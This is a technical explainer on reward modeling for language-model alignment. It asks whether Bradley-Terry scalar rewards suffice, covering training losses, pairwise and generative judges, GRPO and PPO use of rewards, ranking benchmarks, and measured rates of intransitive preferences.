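# Whether Bradley-Terry Scalar Rewards Suffice in Practice for Language-Model Alignment

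## Scalar rewards, pairwise judges and how they are used in training

A reward model is a program, usually a modified language model, that estimates how good a response to a prompt is. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training where a language model that already writes fluent text learns to write the text people prefer. Because nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, developers collect comparisons between answers and train a reward model to predict the outcomes. They then adjust the language model, called the policy, so that its answers earn higher rewards.

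Most reward models return a single number for each response. Developers fit these numbers with the Bradley-Terry (BT) model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Critics object that one number per response cannot represent every pattern of preference, and that a model that reads two responses side by side judges them better. Defenders reply that training needs only a correct ranking. To follow the dispute, readers need to know what a reward model takes as input, what it outputs, and how developers use the output.

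### From a preference record to a score

The training data consists of preference records, each containing a prompt, a response that an annotator chose, and one that the annotator rejected. For example, the prompt might give the angles of a triangle as 27°, 73° and 80° and ask what kind of triangle it is. The chosen response says it is acute and scalene, while the rejected one says it is obtuse. The annotator may be a person or another language model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on one set of about 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o had labeled and on another of 80,000 pairs from existing datasets.

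Annotators often do more than choose the better of two responses. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, they ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. In other projects, annotators mark how strongly they prefer one response. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most developers discard the strength and keep only which response was preferred. Meta's Llama 2 team included the strength in the training loss, but the Llama 3 team removed it after seeing diminishing gains.

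The BT model turns two scores into a probability. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the two scores are 2 and 1. The difference is 1, $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, and the first response should win 73% of comparisons. Now add 5 to both. The scores become 7 and 6, the difference is still 1, and the prediction is still 73%. A score of 7 therefore has no meaning by itself. Moreover, when both responses in every training pair answer the same prompt, the data leave the zero point free for each prompt, so a 7 on one prompt need not be better than a 6 on another.

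To train the model, developers minimize the average of the following loss over all records, with $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31. If the chosen response scores 3 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.05. The loss keeps falling as this gap widens, but by less and less.

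Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, list the assumptions a developer makes by using the Bradley-Terry formula. The first is that each response has one fixed true utility. The second is that each annotator compares two biased readings of those utilities and picks the higher. The third is that the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution across annotators. Replacing this with a Gaussian distribution gives the model Thurstone proposed in 1927. Critics mostly attack the first assumption, because a single utility for each response rules out circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

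Sun and colleagues also point out that the BT model is harder to apply to reward modeling than to ranking players. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous chatbots, it was used to score 130 chatbots from more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 matches per chatbot. In a preference dataset, each response typically appears in only one comparison, and the developer also wants scores for responses that nobody has compared. A reward model must therefore predict the score from the text. Its accuracy on new text has to be measured, because the BT formula doesn't guarantee it.

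### Four designs

The scalar reward model is the standard design. A developer takes a language model and adds a small linear layer, the scalar head, which converts the model's internal state at the end of a response into one number. During training, the model scores the chosen and rejected responses separately, and only the loss compares the two scores. In use, the model also scores each response separately.

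A pairwise preference model, or pairwise classifier, takes the prompt and both responses as one input and returns the probability that the first response is better. It can directly compare matching sentences in the two responses. Its answer may depend on which response comes first, so careful users run each pair in both orders. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tested two early examples alongside scalar models. These were PairRM, with 400 million parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter pair-preference model built on Llama 3.

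A general preference model (GPM) represents each response as a vector and compares two responses using an antisymmetric product of their vectors, which changes sign when the responses are swapped. This allows it to represent a preference cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

A generative reward model, or generative judge, writes its verdict as text. The simplest approach is to prompt an ordinary language model. A well-known prompt, which Lambert reproduces from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, contains the user's question, two answers, and instructions to compare them, ignore their order and length, explain briefly, and end with a code for A, B or a tie. Developers can also train a model to judge. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *RRC* that this training raises the probability of the verdict token that matches the human preference. The judge may write an analysis before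 the verdict or give the verdict alone. Some generative judges read only one response and write a score for it, which is a scalar reward produced without a scalar head or the BT loss.

The designs differ considerably in how many times the model has to run. The table shows the number of runs needed to compare every pair among eight responses to one prompt.

| Design | Input of one call | Output of one call | Calls for eight responses |
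|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | Prompt, one response | One number | 8 |
| Pairwise preference model | Prompt, two responses | Probability that the first is better | 28, or 56 in both orders |
| General preference model | Prompt, one response | One vector | 8, then arithmetic on the vectors |
| Generative judge that compares | Prompt, two responses | Written verdict | 28, or 56 in both orders, each with text to generate |

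A user who does not need every pair can manage with fewer calls, for example by comparing each response with one fixed reference.

### What developers do with a reward

The simplest use is best-of-n selection. The policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user keeps the one with the highest score:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_1,\dots,y_n} r(x, y_j)$$

The policy's weights do not change. The result depends only on which response scores highest, so any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves it unchanged. Developers also use the method to make training data. They keep the best responses and train the policy to imitate them, which is called rejection sampling.

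Reinforcement learning does change the weights. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert describes the core objective as a proxy for human preferences combined with a penalty on distance:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

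Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $D$ is a set of prompts, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually the policy as it was before this stage of training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference. The objective penalizes this divergence because a reward model only approximates human judgment. On text unlike its training data, the reward model may give high scores to responses that people would dislike, and without the penalty the policy will drift towards them. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty; Malik and colleagues used 0.05 in their main experiments. Unlike best-of-n selection, this objective depends on the size of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten.

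An older algorithm for this objective, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an additional model, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. A response then counts as good if it beats the expectation. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) dispenses with the critic. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm computes an advantage for each:

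$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The objective can still include the KL penalty, as in the full version given in *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026).

If four responses score 2, 1, 0 and −1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.12, so GRPO gives them advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Adding 5 to every score, or multiplying every score by ten, leaves the advantages unchanged. GRPO therefore removes the arbitrary zero point of a BT score and the overall scale of the scores within the group, but keeps their relative spacing.

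Dividing by the standard deviation means that a difference that is probably noise can affect the policy as much as a large and meaningful one. If three responses score 2.00 and the fourth scores 2.01, the fourth receives an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. The advantages would be the same if the fourth had scored 12. If all four scores are equal, the standard deviation is zero and the division fails. *OR Else* (2026) explains that implementations add a small constant to the denominator to prevent this. The advantages are then all zero, and the policy learns nothing about preference from that group.

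PPO and GRPO both need one number for each response. A scalar reward model outputs that number directly. With a pairwise judge, the user has to compute it from the judge's verdicts, and can do so in more than one way.

### Tests of ranking

Researchers test a reward model either by checking whether it ranks responses correctly on records it did not see in training, or by training a policy with it and testing the policy. The first method takes much less compute, and most published comparisons rely on it.

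RewardBench, from Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, was the first widely used test of how well reward models rank responses. Its main part has nearly 3,000 examples, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, in four sections: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. In the code questions, for instance, the chosen response is a correct program and the rejected one has a bug. A scalar model scores each response separately and is counted as correct if it scores the chosen one higher, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

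RewardBench 2 is harder than the original benchmark, and models score about 20 points lower on it. Malik and colleagues collected 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unreleased questions from real users. In five of the six domains, the model must rank one correct response above three wrong ones, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing to 25%.

The sixth domain, Ties, differs from the others in testing the size of reward gaps as well as the ranking. Its prompts can have several right answers. "Name a color of the rainbow", for example, has seven, and any number of wrong ones. Part of the score depends on whether every right answer ranks above every wrong answer. The rest depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the gap between the highest-rewarded and lowest-rewarded right answers. A model that rewards "red" far more than "green" loses points even if it never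 ranks a wrong answer above a right one. In reinforcement learning, such a model would train the policy to say "red" every time.

Results for pairwise and generative judges on RewardBench 2 are not always comparable, because a judge that compares responses can be tested in several ways. Malik and colleagues tried showing all four responses at once and asking for a rating of each alone, and they reported whichever worked better for each model. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) shows all four at once, in shuffled order, and leaves out the Ties domain. This reduces the set to 1,763 cases, and the resulting five-domain average is not comparable with a six-domain one. Scores also become outdated quickly. The best model in Malik and colleagues' 2025 paper was a scalar one, with 84.1%, while *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports about 94% for Kimi-K3 and Gemma-4-31B, two language models used as judges.

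*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a reward model's scores depend on content or on style. GPT-4o wrote most of the correct and incorrect responses, so that the source of a response would reveal little about whether it was correct. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly replaced by "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

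Each response in the benchmark comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Liu and colleagues compare every style of the correct response with every style of the incorrect one, which gives a three-by-three table of accuracies for each domain. They summarize the table with three accuracies. "Normal" covers pairs with the same style, "easy" covers pairs in which the correct response has the richer style, and "hard" covers pairs in which the incorrect response does. In 2024 a leading scalar model scored 46.6% under style interference, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

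*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) has a stricter rule for consistency. Each of its 350 pairs contains one correct and one incorrect answer to a difficult question in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or coding, chosen from several answers sampled from a single model. A judge sees each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and is marked wrong on that pair if it contradicts itself. A judge that guesses independently each time therefore scores only 25% on average, and one that always picks the first response scores zero. A scalar reward model's scores do not depend on the order, so its chance level remains 50%.

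### Tests of the trained policy

The second kind of test evaluates what the policy writes after training. Two benchmarks are common in this literature, and both use a language model as the judge.

AlpacaEval 2 compares a policy's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the policy's response is better, and the average of these probabilities is the win rate. The judge clearly favors long answers, which easily distorts the result. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

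They correct for length with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from which model wrote the response, how its length differs from the baseline's, and how difficult the instruction is. They then set the length difference to zero and recompute the win rate. This length-controlled win rate moved only between 41.9% and 51.6% under the same manipulation, and its rank correlation with human rankings on Chatbot Arena was 0.98, up from 0.94 without the correction. The two versions can differ widely for the same model. Length control raised Claude 3 Opus from 29.0% to 40.4%, so a win rate is hard to interpret unless its version is stated. This matters for the choice of reward model because a policy can raise its uncorrected win rate just by learning to write longer responses.

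Arena-Hard uses fewer and harder prompts. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) selected 500 from some 200,000 Chatbot Arena queries, favoring specific, technical questions. A judge compares each response with a baseline model's, such as an early GPT-4's, on a five-point scale and in both orders, which makes 1,000 judgments per policy. Li and colleagues then fit a BT model to the judgments to rank the policies. Wang and colleagues use a second, newer version, and two scores can be compared only if they come from the same version.

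Both benchmarks are graded by a generative judge that compares pairs. A policy trained on rewards from a similar judge may have learned that judge's preferences as well as how to write better, and the win rate alone does not separate the two.

### What it means for a scalar reward to suffice

Whether a scalar reward suffices may be any of three questions, and answering yes to one does not settle the others.

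The first question is whether a scalar can represent the preferences. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no scalar reward model can reproduce all three choices, however well it is trained, because no three numbers can be ordered that way. Data is needed to determine whether such cycles occur often enough to matter.

The second question is whether a scalar model ranks unseen responses correctly. It may fail to do so even when preferences are perfectly consistent, because scoring a response alone may be harder than comparing it with another. A pairwise model may also fail on preferences that a scalar could easily represent. RewardBench and its successors measure how accurately models rank unseen responses, mostly on questions that have a right answer.

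The third is whether the reward trains a good policy. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model's purpose is to identify good responses, so a reward is adequate if it ranks responses in the same order as the true utility, whatever the size of the gaps between them. They call this property order consistency. It is exactly what best-of-n selection requires, but it is less clearly sufficient for the KL-penalized objective, where the size of the gaps affects how far the policy moves.

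Measured results also show that the second and third questions need separate answers. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models for best-of-16 selection and found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the responses it selected. They then trained policies by PPO with 17 scalar BT models. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality. However, some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy, because they had been built on a different base model from the policy or trained on a different range of prompts. All 17 were scalar, so the experiment does not show whether scalar or pairwise models are better. It does mean that a lead of several points in ranking accuracy, for either kind of model, is weak evidence about the quality of the trained policy.

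## Checking whether preferences contain cycles that a scalar cannot represent

Since no scalar reward model can reproduce a preference cycle, the practical questions are how often cycles occur and how much accuracy they cost.

### The cost of a cycle

A scalar model can rank three responses in six ways. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, three of those rankings (ABC, BCA and CAB) match two of these preferences, and the other three match only one. If a test contains each pair equally often, a scalar model can reach at most 66.7% accuracy on the cycle.

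BT training does not optimize for this ceiling. If every pair has the same number of labels and all the labels follow the cycle, the loss is lowest when the three scores are equal, at 0.69 per record. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 would rank two pairs correctly, but their average loss is 0.92 because they misrank the third pair by a wide margin. Training therefore pushes the scores together, and small errors in the fit determine the final order.

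In most datasets, only some prompts have cyclic preferences. Suppose each test prompt has three responses, annotators have labeled all three pairs, and the labels form a cycle for a share $q$ of the prompts. A scalar model gets at least one of the three pairs wrong on each of those prompts, so its accuracy cannot exceed $1 - q/3$. If 3% of prompts have cycles, the ceiling is 99%. The ceiling falls to two-thirds only when every prompt has a cycle, as in the artificial datasets that researchers build to test vector-based models.

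### Preferences that break the formula but keep the ranking

Preferences can also violate the BT model without forming a cycle. In the BT model, score differences add up, which means that odds multiply. If A beats B in 70% of comparisons, the odds are 7 to 3. If B also beats C in 70%, the model predicts

$$\frac{P(A \succ C)}{1 - P(A \succ C)} = \frac{7}{3} \times \frac{7}{3} \approx 5.44, \qquad P(A \succ C) \approx 84.5\%$$

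Now suppose annotators prefer A to C only 70% of the time. No set of BT scores matches all three percentages. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best fit predicts 64% for A over B, 64% for B over C and 76% for A over C. All three predictions are wrong, but the scores still rank the responses in the correct order, A, B, C, so best-of-n selection would always pick the response annotators prefer.

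The table keeps the first two preferences at 70% and varies the third.

| Share preferring A to C | What fails |
|---|---|
| 84.5% | Nothing. The BT model fits exactly. |
| 70% | Additivity. The BT percentages are wrong. |
| 60% | Also strong stochastic transitivity, the rule that A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and as often as B beats C. |
| 40% | Also transitivity. The preferences form a cycle, and no scalar fits. |

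*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of a mild departure from the BT model. Its judge preferred GPT-4-Turbo to GPT-4o 50% of the time, and GPT-4o to Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. The BT model therefore predicts 68% for GPT-4-Turbo over Claude 3 Opus. The actual figure was 72%, which violates additivity but does not change the ranking.

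### When the fit overrules a majority

Broken additivity can sometimes be harmful. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes five people ranking colors. Two prefer red to green and green to blue, while the other three prefer blue to red and red to green. Blue therefore beats both red and green by three votes to two. The majority preferences contain no cycle, and a scalar could rank blue first.

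A BT model fitted to these votes ranks red first. When every pair has the same number of comparisons and the reward function can take any form, the BT fit orders the options by total wins, a voting rule called the Borda count. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) credits this result to Siththaranjan and colleagues. Red has seven wins, five of them against green, while blue has six and green has two. The fitted model gives red a 58% chance of beating blue, although blue won 60% of their comparisons. A response can therefore rank above one that most people prefer to it if it beats a weak third response by a wide enough margin.

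In 2025, Xiao and colleagues responded to the criticism that RLHF doesn't follow majority preferences. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), they found that when a single evaluator labels each comparison, RLHF follows pairwise majorities and ranks first any response that beats every other response.

This is because, with one label per pair, a win over green in the color example counts once, however many people would have agreed with it. If the labels contain no cycle, the best of $n$ responses has $n-1$ wins, the next has $n-2$, and so on, so counting wins recovers the order exactly. Most preference datasets have about one label per pair, but each label is then a single person's choice. In the color example, a randomly chosen voter would pick red over blue 40% of the time. The guarantee therefore applies to the labels in the dataset, which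 may differ from what most people prefer.

### How consistent annotators produce a cycle

Nobody has to be inconsistent for a group to have cyclic preferences. Condorcet, a French mathematician, described the problem for elections in 1785. With three annotators and three responses, it looks like this:

| Annotator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

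Annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, annotators 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each comparison has a two-to-one majority, and these majority preferences form a cycle.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that when there are no exact ties, a scalar reward can capture majority preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. They define a reward as capturing the preferences if, for every pair of responses, it gives the higher score to the one the majority prefers. Without a cycle, the majority preferences put the responses in a single order, and any scores that decrease along that order capture them. The theorem covers every scalar reward, however developers train it.

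They also showed that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so it is enough to check triples. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

Their second result concerns how likely cycles are. They assume that each annotator draws a ranking from the Luce model, in which every response has a positive weight $\lambda$. The annotator picks a first response with probability proportional to its weight, then picks the next from those left, and so on:

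$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ y_3) = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\lambda_3} \times \frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_2+\lambda_3}$$

With at least three annotators and weights within fixed bounds, the probability of at least one cycle among $n$ responses is at least $1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$, where the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the number of annotators and the bounds. This probability approaches 1 as $n$ grows. Liu and colleagues conclude that developers should model pairwise preferences directly.

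One cycle is not enough to support that conclusion. If three annotators rank three responses and all six rankings are equally likely, 12 of the $6^3 = 216$ combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or 5.6%. Liu and colleagues obtained a similar figure, about 6%, by randomly sampling how a population divides among the six rankings. At a rate of 5.6%, about three of the 56 triples in a set of eight responses would be cyclic on average, as would 31 of the 560 triples in a set of 16. A prompt with 16 responses will therefore almost certainly contain a cycle, even though the expected share of cyclic triples is still 5.6%.

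Cycles quickly become less common as annotators agree more. Three annotators produce a cycle 2.5% of the time if the three responses have weights of 4, 2 and 1, and 0.3% of the time if the weights are 16, 4 and 1. The theorem applies in all these cases because any fixed bounds on the weights are enough.

The argument is weaker still because, under the Luce model, an annotator places response $i$ above response $j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$, which is the BT formula. If the weights differ, a large enough population of such annotators has no majority cycles, and a BT model fits its preferences perfectly. The cycles in the theorem arise because a small panel of fixed size judges more and more responses. A developer who treats the panel as a sample of a wider public has no reason to reproduce these cycles. Cycles persist in a large population only if it contains groups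 with conflicting rankings, like those of the three annotators in the table.

Even a persistent cycle may not affect which response is best. In an example from Liu and colleagues, A beats B 51% of the time, B beats C 51% of the time, and C beats A 54% of the time. A fourth response, D, beats A, B and C 53%, 52% and 51% of the time, respectively. No scalar can represent all six preferences, but a BT fit still ranks D first, so best-of-n selection would choose it. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to win pairwise comparisons against any rival policy, would also select D. Such an overall winner becomes less likely as the number of responses $n$ grows, but the decline is slow. With three annotators under the Luce model, the probability falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

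### Telling noise and position bias from stable cycles

Labels can form a cycle even when the underlying preferences do not. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, and each label is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others. The labels form a cycle if only the A–C label is wrong, or if only the A–C label is right. The total probability is

$$e(1-e)^2 + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e)$$

An error rate of 10% produces cycles in 9% of triples, 20% produces them in 16%, and pure guessing produces them in 25%. A high measured cycle rate may therefore mean only that the annotators were careless or that the responses were hard to tell apart.

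Position bias can produce cycles too. A judge that always picks the response shown first will produce a cycle if the tester shows the pairs as A–B, B–C and C–A, but a consistent ranking if the tester shows the last pair as A–C. Running each pair in both orders reveals the bias.

A cycle is stable if it persists when the comparisons are repeated and when the responses are shown in reverse order. Only stable cycles count against scalar rewards. A scalar model doesn't need to reproduce cycles that come from noise or position bias, and some developers remove such records before training.

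### Measured rates for language-model judges

Language models now label much of the data used to train reward models, and researchers can ask them to compare every pair of responses. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges on the AlpacaEval instructions. They chose four sets of three models, some far apart in ability and some close together, and had each judge compare the three models' responses to each instruction in pairs. The judge saw each pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the resulting probabilities.

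They include more than cycles in their headline figures. They treat any average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and they count several patterns that include ties as violations. For example, a judge might prefer A to B but rate both level with C, which can easily happen when the differences are small. By this count, GPT-4-Turbo was inconsistent on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions. They also report results without the tie rule, where only true cycles count, and the range drops to 0.25% to 2.9%.

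Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured intransitivity on MT-Bench, which has six responses to each question. They judged each pair in both orders and tested two ways of combining the results. The first averaged the judge's probabilities before picking a winner, and the second took a verdict from each order and called the pair a tie if they disagreed. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, used Llama 3 models to judge responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They varied the order of the responses and counted every case in which A beat B and B beat C but A did not beat C.

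| Source | Judge | What counts as a violation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Cycles only | 0.25–2.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Cycles and some patterns with ties | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Cycles only | 0.25–2.0% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Cycles and some patterns with ties | 20.9–22.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Violations after averaging probabilities | 0.3% without reasoning, 0.7% with |
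| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Violations after combining verdicts, including ties | 2.2% without reasoning, 2.6% with |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Violations after averaging probabilities | 2.3% without reasoning, 4.0% with |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Violations after combining verdicts, including ties | 21.8% without reasoning, 23.4% with |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama-3-70B | A beats B, B beats C, A does not beat C | 7.6% |
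| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | A beats B, B beats C, A does not beat C | 10.8% |

The measured rate of cycles depends as much on how a cycle is defined as on which judge is used. For the same judge and responses, counting ties can multiply the rate by ten. Strict counts, which exclude ties, are the relevant ones for scalar rewards because a scalar model can represent a near-tie by giving two responses almost equal scores.

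Most of the strict cycles also depend on verdicts that change with the order of the responses. In the set with the three most closely matched models, GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts formed 23 cycles over 805 instructions. In 22 of them, at least one verdict changed when Xu and colleagues reversed the order. That left one cycle among the 217 instructions on which all three verdicts were stable.

Averaging over instructions had a similar effect. A comparison of 20 models by their average win rates found no cycle. Repeating the comparison with a single call per pair and a random order produced a cycle in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

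A judge with a low rate of cycles is not necessarily a good one. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced few strict cycles, but the order of the responses affected its judgments on more than 96% of instructions. Xu and colleagues suspect that once they had averaged out this position bias, other fixed biases, such as a preference for long answers, decided the outcome. A length bias can keep cycles rare because a judge that always picks the longer response is perfectly transitive.

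A judge with a higher rate of intransitivity is not always less accurate. When Wang and colleagues averaged the probabilities on MT-Bench, letting GPT-4o reason before its verdict raised both its accuracy, from 85.9% to 87.3%, and its rate of intransitivity, from 0.3% to 0.7%. Both also rose for Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy went from 76.5% to 80.0%. But on RewardBench, reasoning lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 90.5% to 88.6%.

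Xu and colleagues also found more cycles with reasoning. GPT-4-Turbo's count rose from 23 to 47, but again only one occurred where the verdicts were stable. The count probably rose because reasoning makes the judge more certain of each verdict, an effect Wang and colleagues measured. If a judge is almost certain of opposite answers in the two orders, the average is near 50%, and a tiny difference decides the winner.

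These rates cause only small losses for a scalar model that learns from such a judge. A rate of 2.9% limits the model's agreement with the judge to 99.0%, and a rate of 0.7% limits it to 99.8%. Even if all of the 10.8% that Tripathi and colleagues found for Llama-3-8B were true cycles, the limit would be 96.4%. The upper end of the strict range for GPT-4-Turbo is more relevant for reinforcement learning, because the rate was highest when the three models were close in ability, and in GRPO all the responses in a group come from the same policy. All the judges in the table date from 2023 or 2024, so a developer who uses a current model should measure its rate.

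### Language models' own choices

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that not all of the inconsistency is noise. They gave seven open-weight models every pair from each of four sets of 50 items. In two opinion tasks, the models chose which of two jokes was funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit. In two factual tasks, they compared the populations of US cities and the half-lives of isotopes. Each pair appeared in both orders and with four different prompts.

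They measured violations of strong stochastic transitivity. For each triple, they calculated how far A's win rate against C fell short of the larger of A's win rate against B and B's win rate against C, then averaged these shortfalls. They compared the average with those from 1,000 simulated datasets in which a single ranking and random noise produced all the choices. In nearly every case, the models' shortfall was larger than noise could explain. It remained larger within each fixed combination of prompt and order. Fixing the order does not remove a bias towards the first position, but the shortfall also exceeded noise when they pooled both orders.

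The excess was 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations and about 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas. These figures don't measure how often cycles occur, because a shortfall can occur while A still beats C. Some triples did form cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

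Chawla and colleagues propose that each model switches between several internally consistent rankings, much as Condorcet's annotators do. In most cases, a mixture of up to five BT rankings predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking, and often better. On this account, a single score per item averages over distinct rankings.

On the factual tasks, such a mixture can represent errors. Cities have one correct order by population, yet explaining the answers of four of the seven models required several rankings. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in the most common one. A reward model that preserved this pattern would preserve a mistake, so evidence that a model's choices do not fit one ranking does not show that a more flexible reward model would be better, especially on questions with right answers.

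### Human judgments

None of these studies reports how often cycles occur in human judgments of language-model responses. Wang and colleagues note that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. Liu and colleagues cite an example of cyclic preferences that Kurrild-Klitgaard documented in 2001, long before language models, but a single example does not show how common such preferences are.

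The usual formats for preference data also prevent cycles from appearing. If each response appears in only one comparison, no triple has labels for all three pairs. If an annotator ranks several responses, as annotators did for InstructGPT, the resulting pairs cannot contain a cycle, even if the annotator would have given cyclic preferences when comparing each pair separately. So the absence of cycles in such a dataset is not evidence that people's preferences are transitive.

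Majority cycles require people to disagree systematically, and the evidence for that is better. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to human votes on the same car dilemmas, taken from the Moral Machine experiment. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, favored children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favored doctors, executives and other high-status people over them. A third, with 15%, resembled neither. Conflicting groups can produce a majority cycle but don't always. If one group holds more than half the votes and ranks consistently, its ranking decides every pairwise vote and no cycle can occur.

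A developer can measure directly how often preferences form cycles. This takes a few hundred prompts, three responses to each from the policy that the developer intends to train, and labels for all three pairs in both orders. A second round of labels for the same pairs is needed to estimate the noise. If each label is wrong with probability $e$, two labels for the same pair disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$, which is twice the rate of cycles that noise alone would produce. So if repeated labels disagree 20% of the time, about 10% of triples should contain cycles even if everyone's preferences are transitive. This baseline is rough, because people make more errors on close pairs than on easy ones. If the measured rate is well above it, the developer has reason to collect more labels on the cyclic triples and check whether the cycles are stable.

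## Deciding whether policy optimization needs only the ranking or also the margins

If preferences contain few stable cycles, a scalar model can in principle rank responses correctly. But two rewards with the same ranking can differ greatly in their margins, the distances they put between responses. Best-of-n selection uses only the ranking, while reinforcement learning also uses the margins. A reward that ranks every response correctly can therefore still train a policy slowly, or towards a different mix of responses.

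### Why a correct ranking might be enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a correct ranking is enough because a reward model's purpose is to identify good responses. On this view, the developer needs the true reward only up to a monotone transformation, a function that preserves the order of its inputs. Cubing every reward, for example, changes the margins but not the ranking.

Formally, a learned reward $\hat r$ is order-consistent with the true reward $r$ if, for any two prompt-response pairs with different true rewards,

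$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1) - \hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2)\big) > 0$$

The product is positive when both differences have the same sign, so the same response scores higher under both rewards. The two responses may answer different prompts, whereas best-of-n selection and GRPO compare only responses to the same prompt, so the condition is stricter than either method requires.

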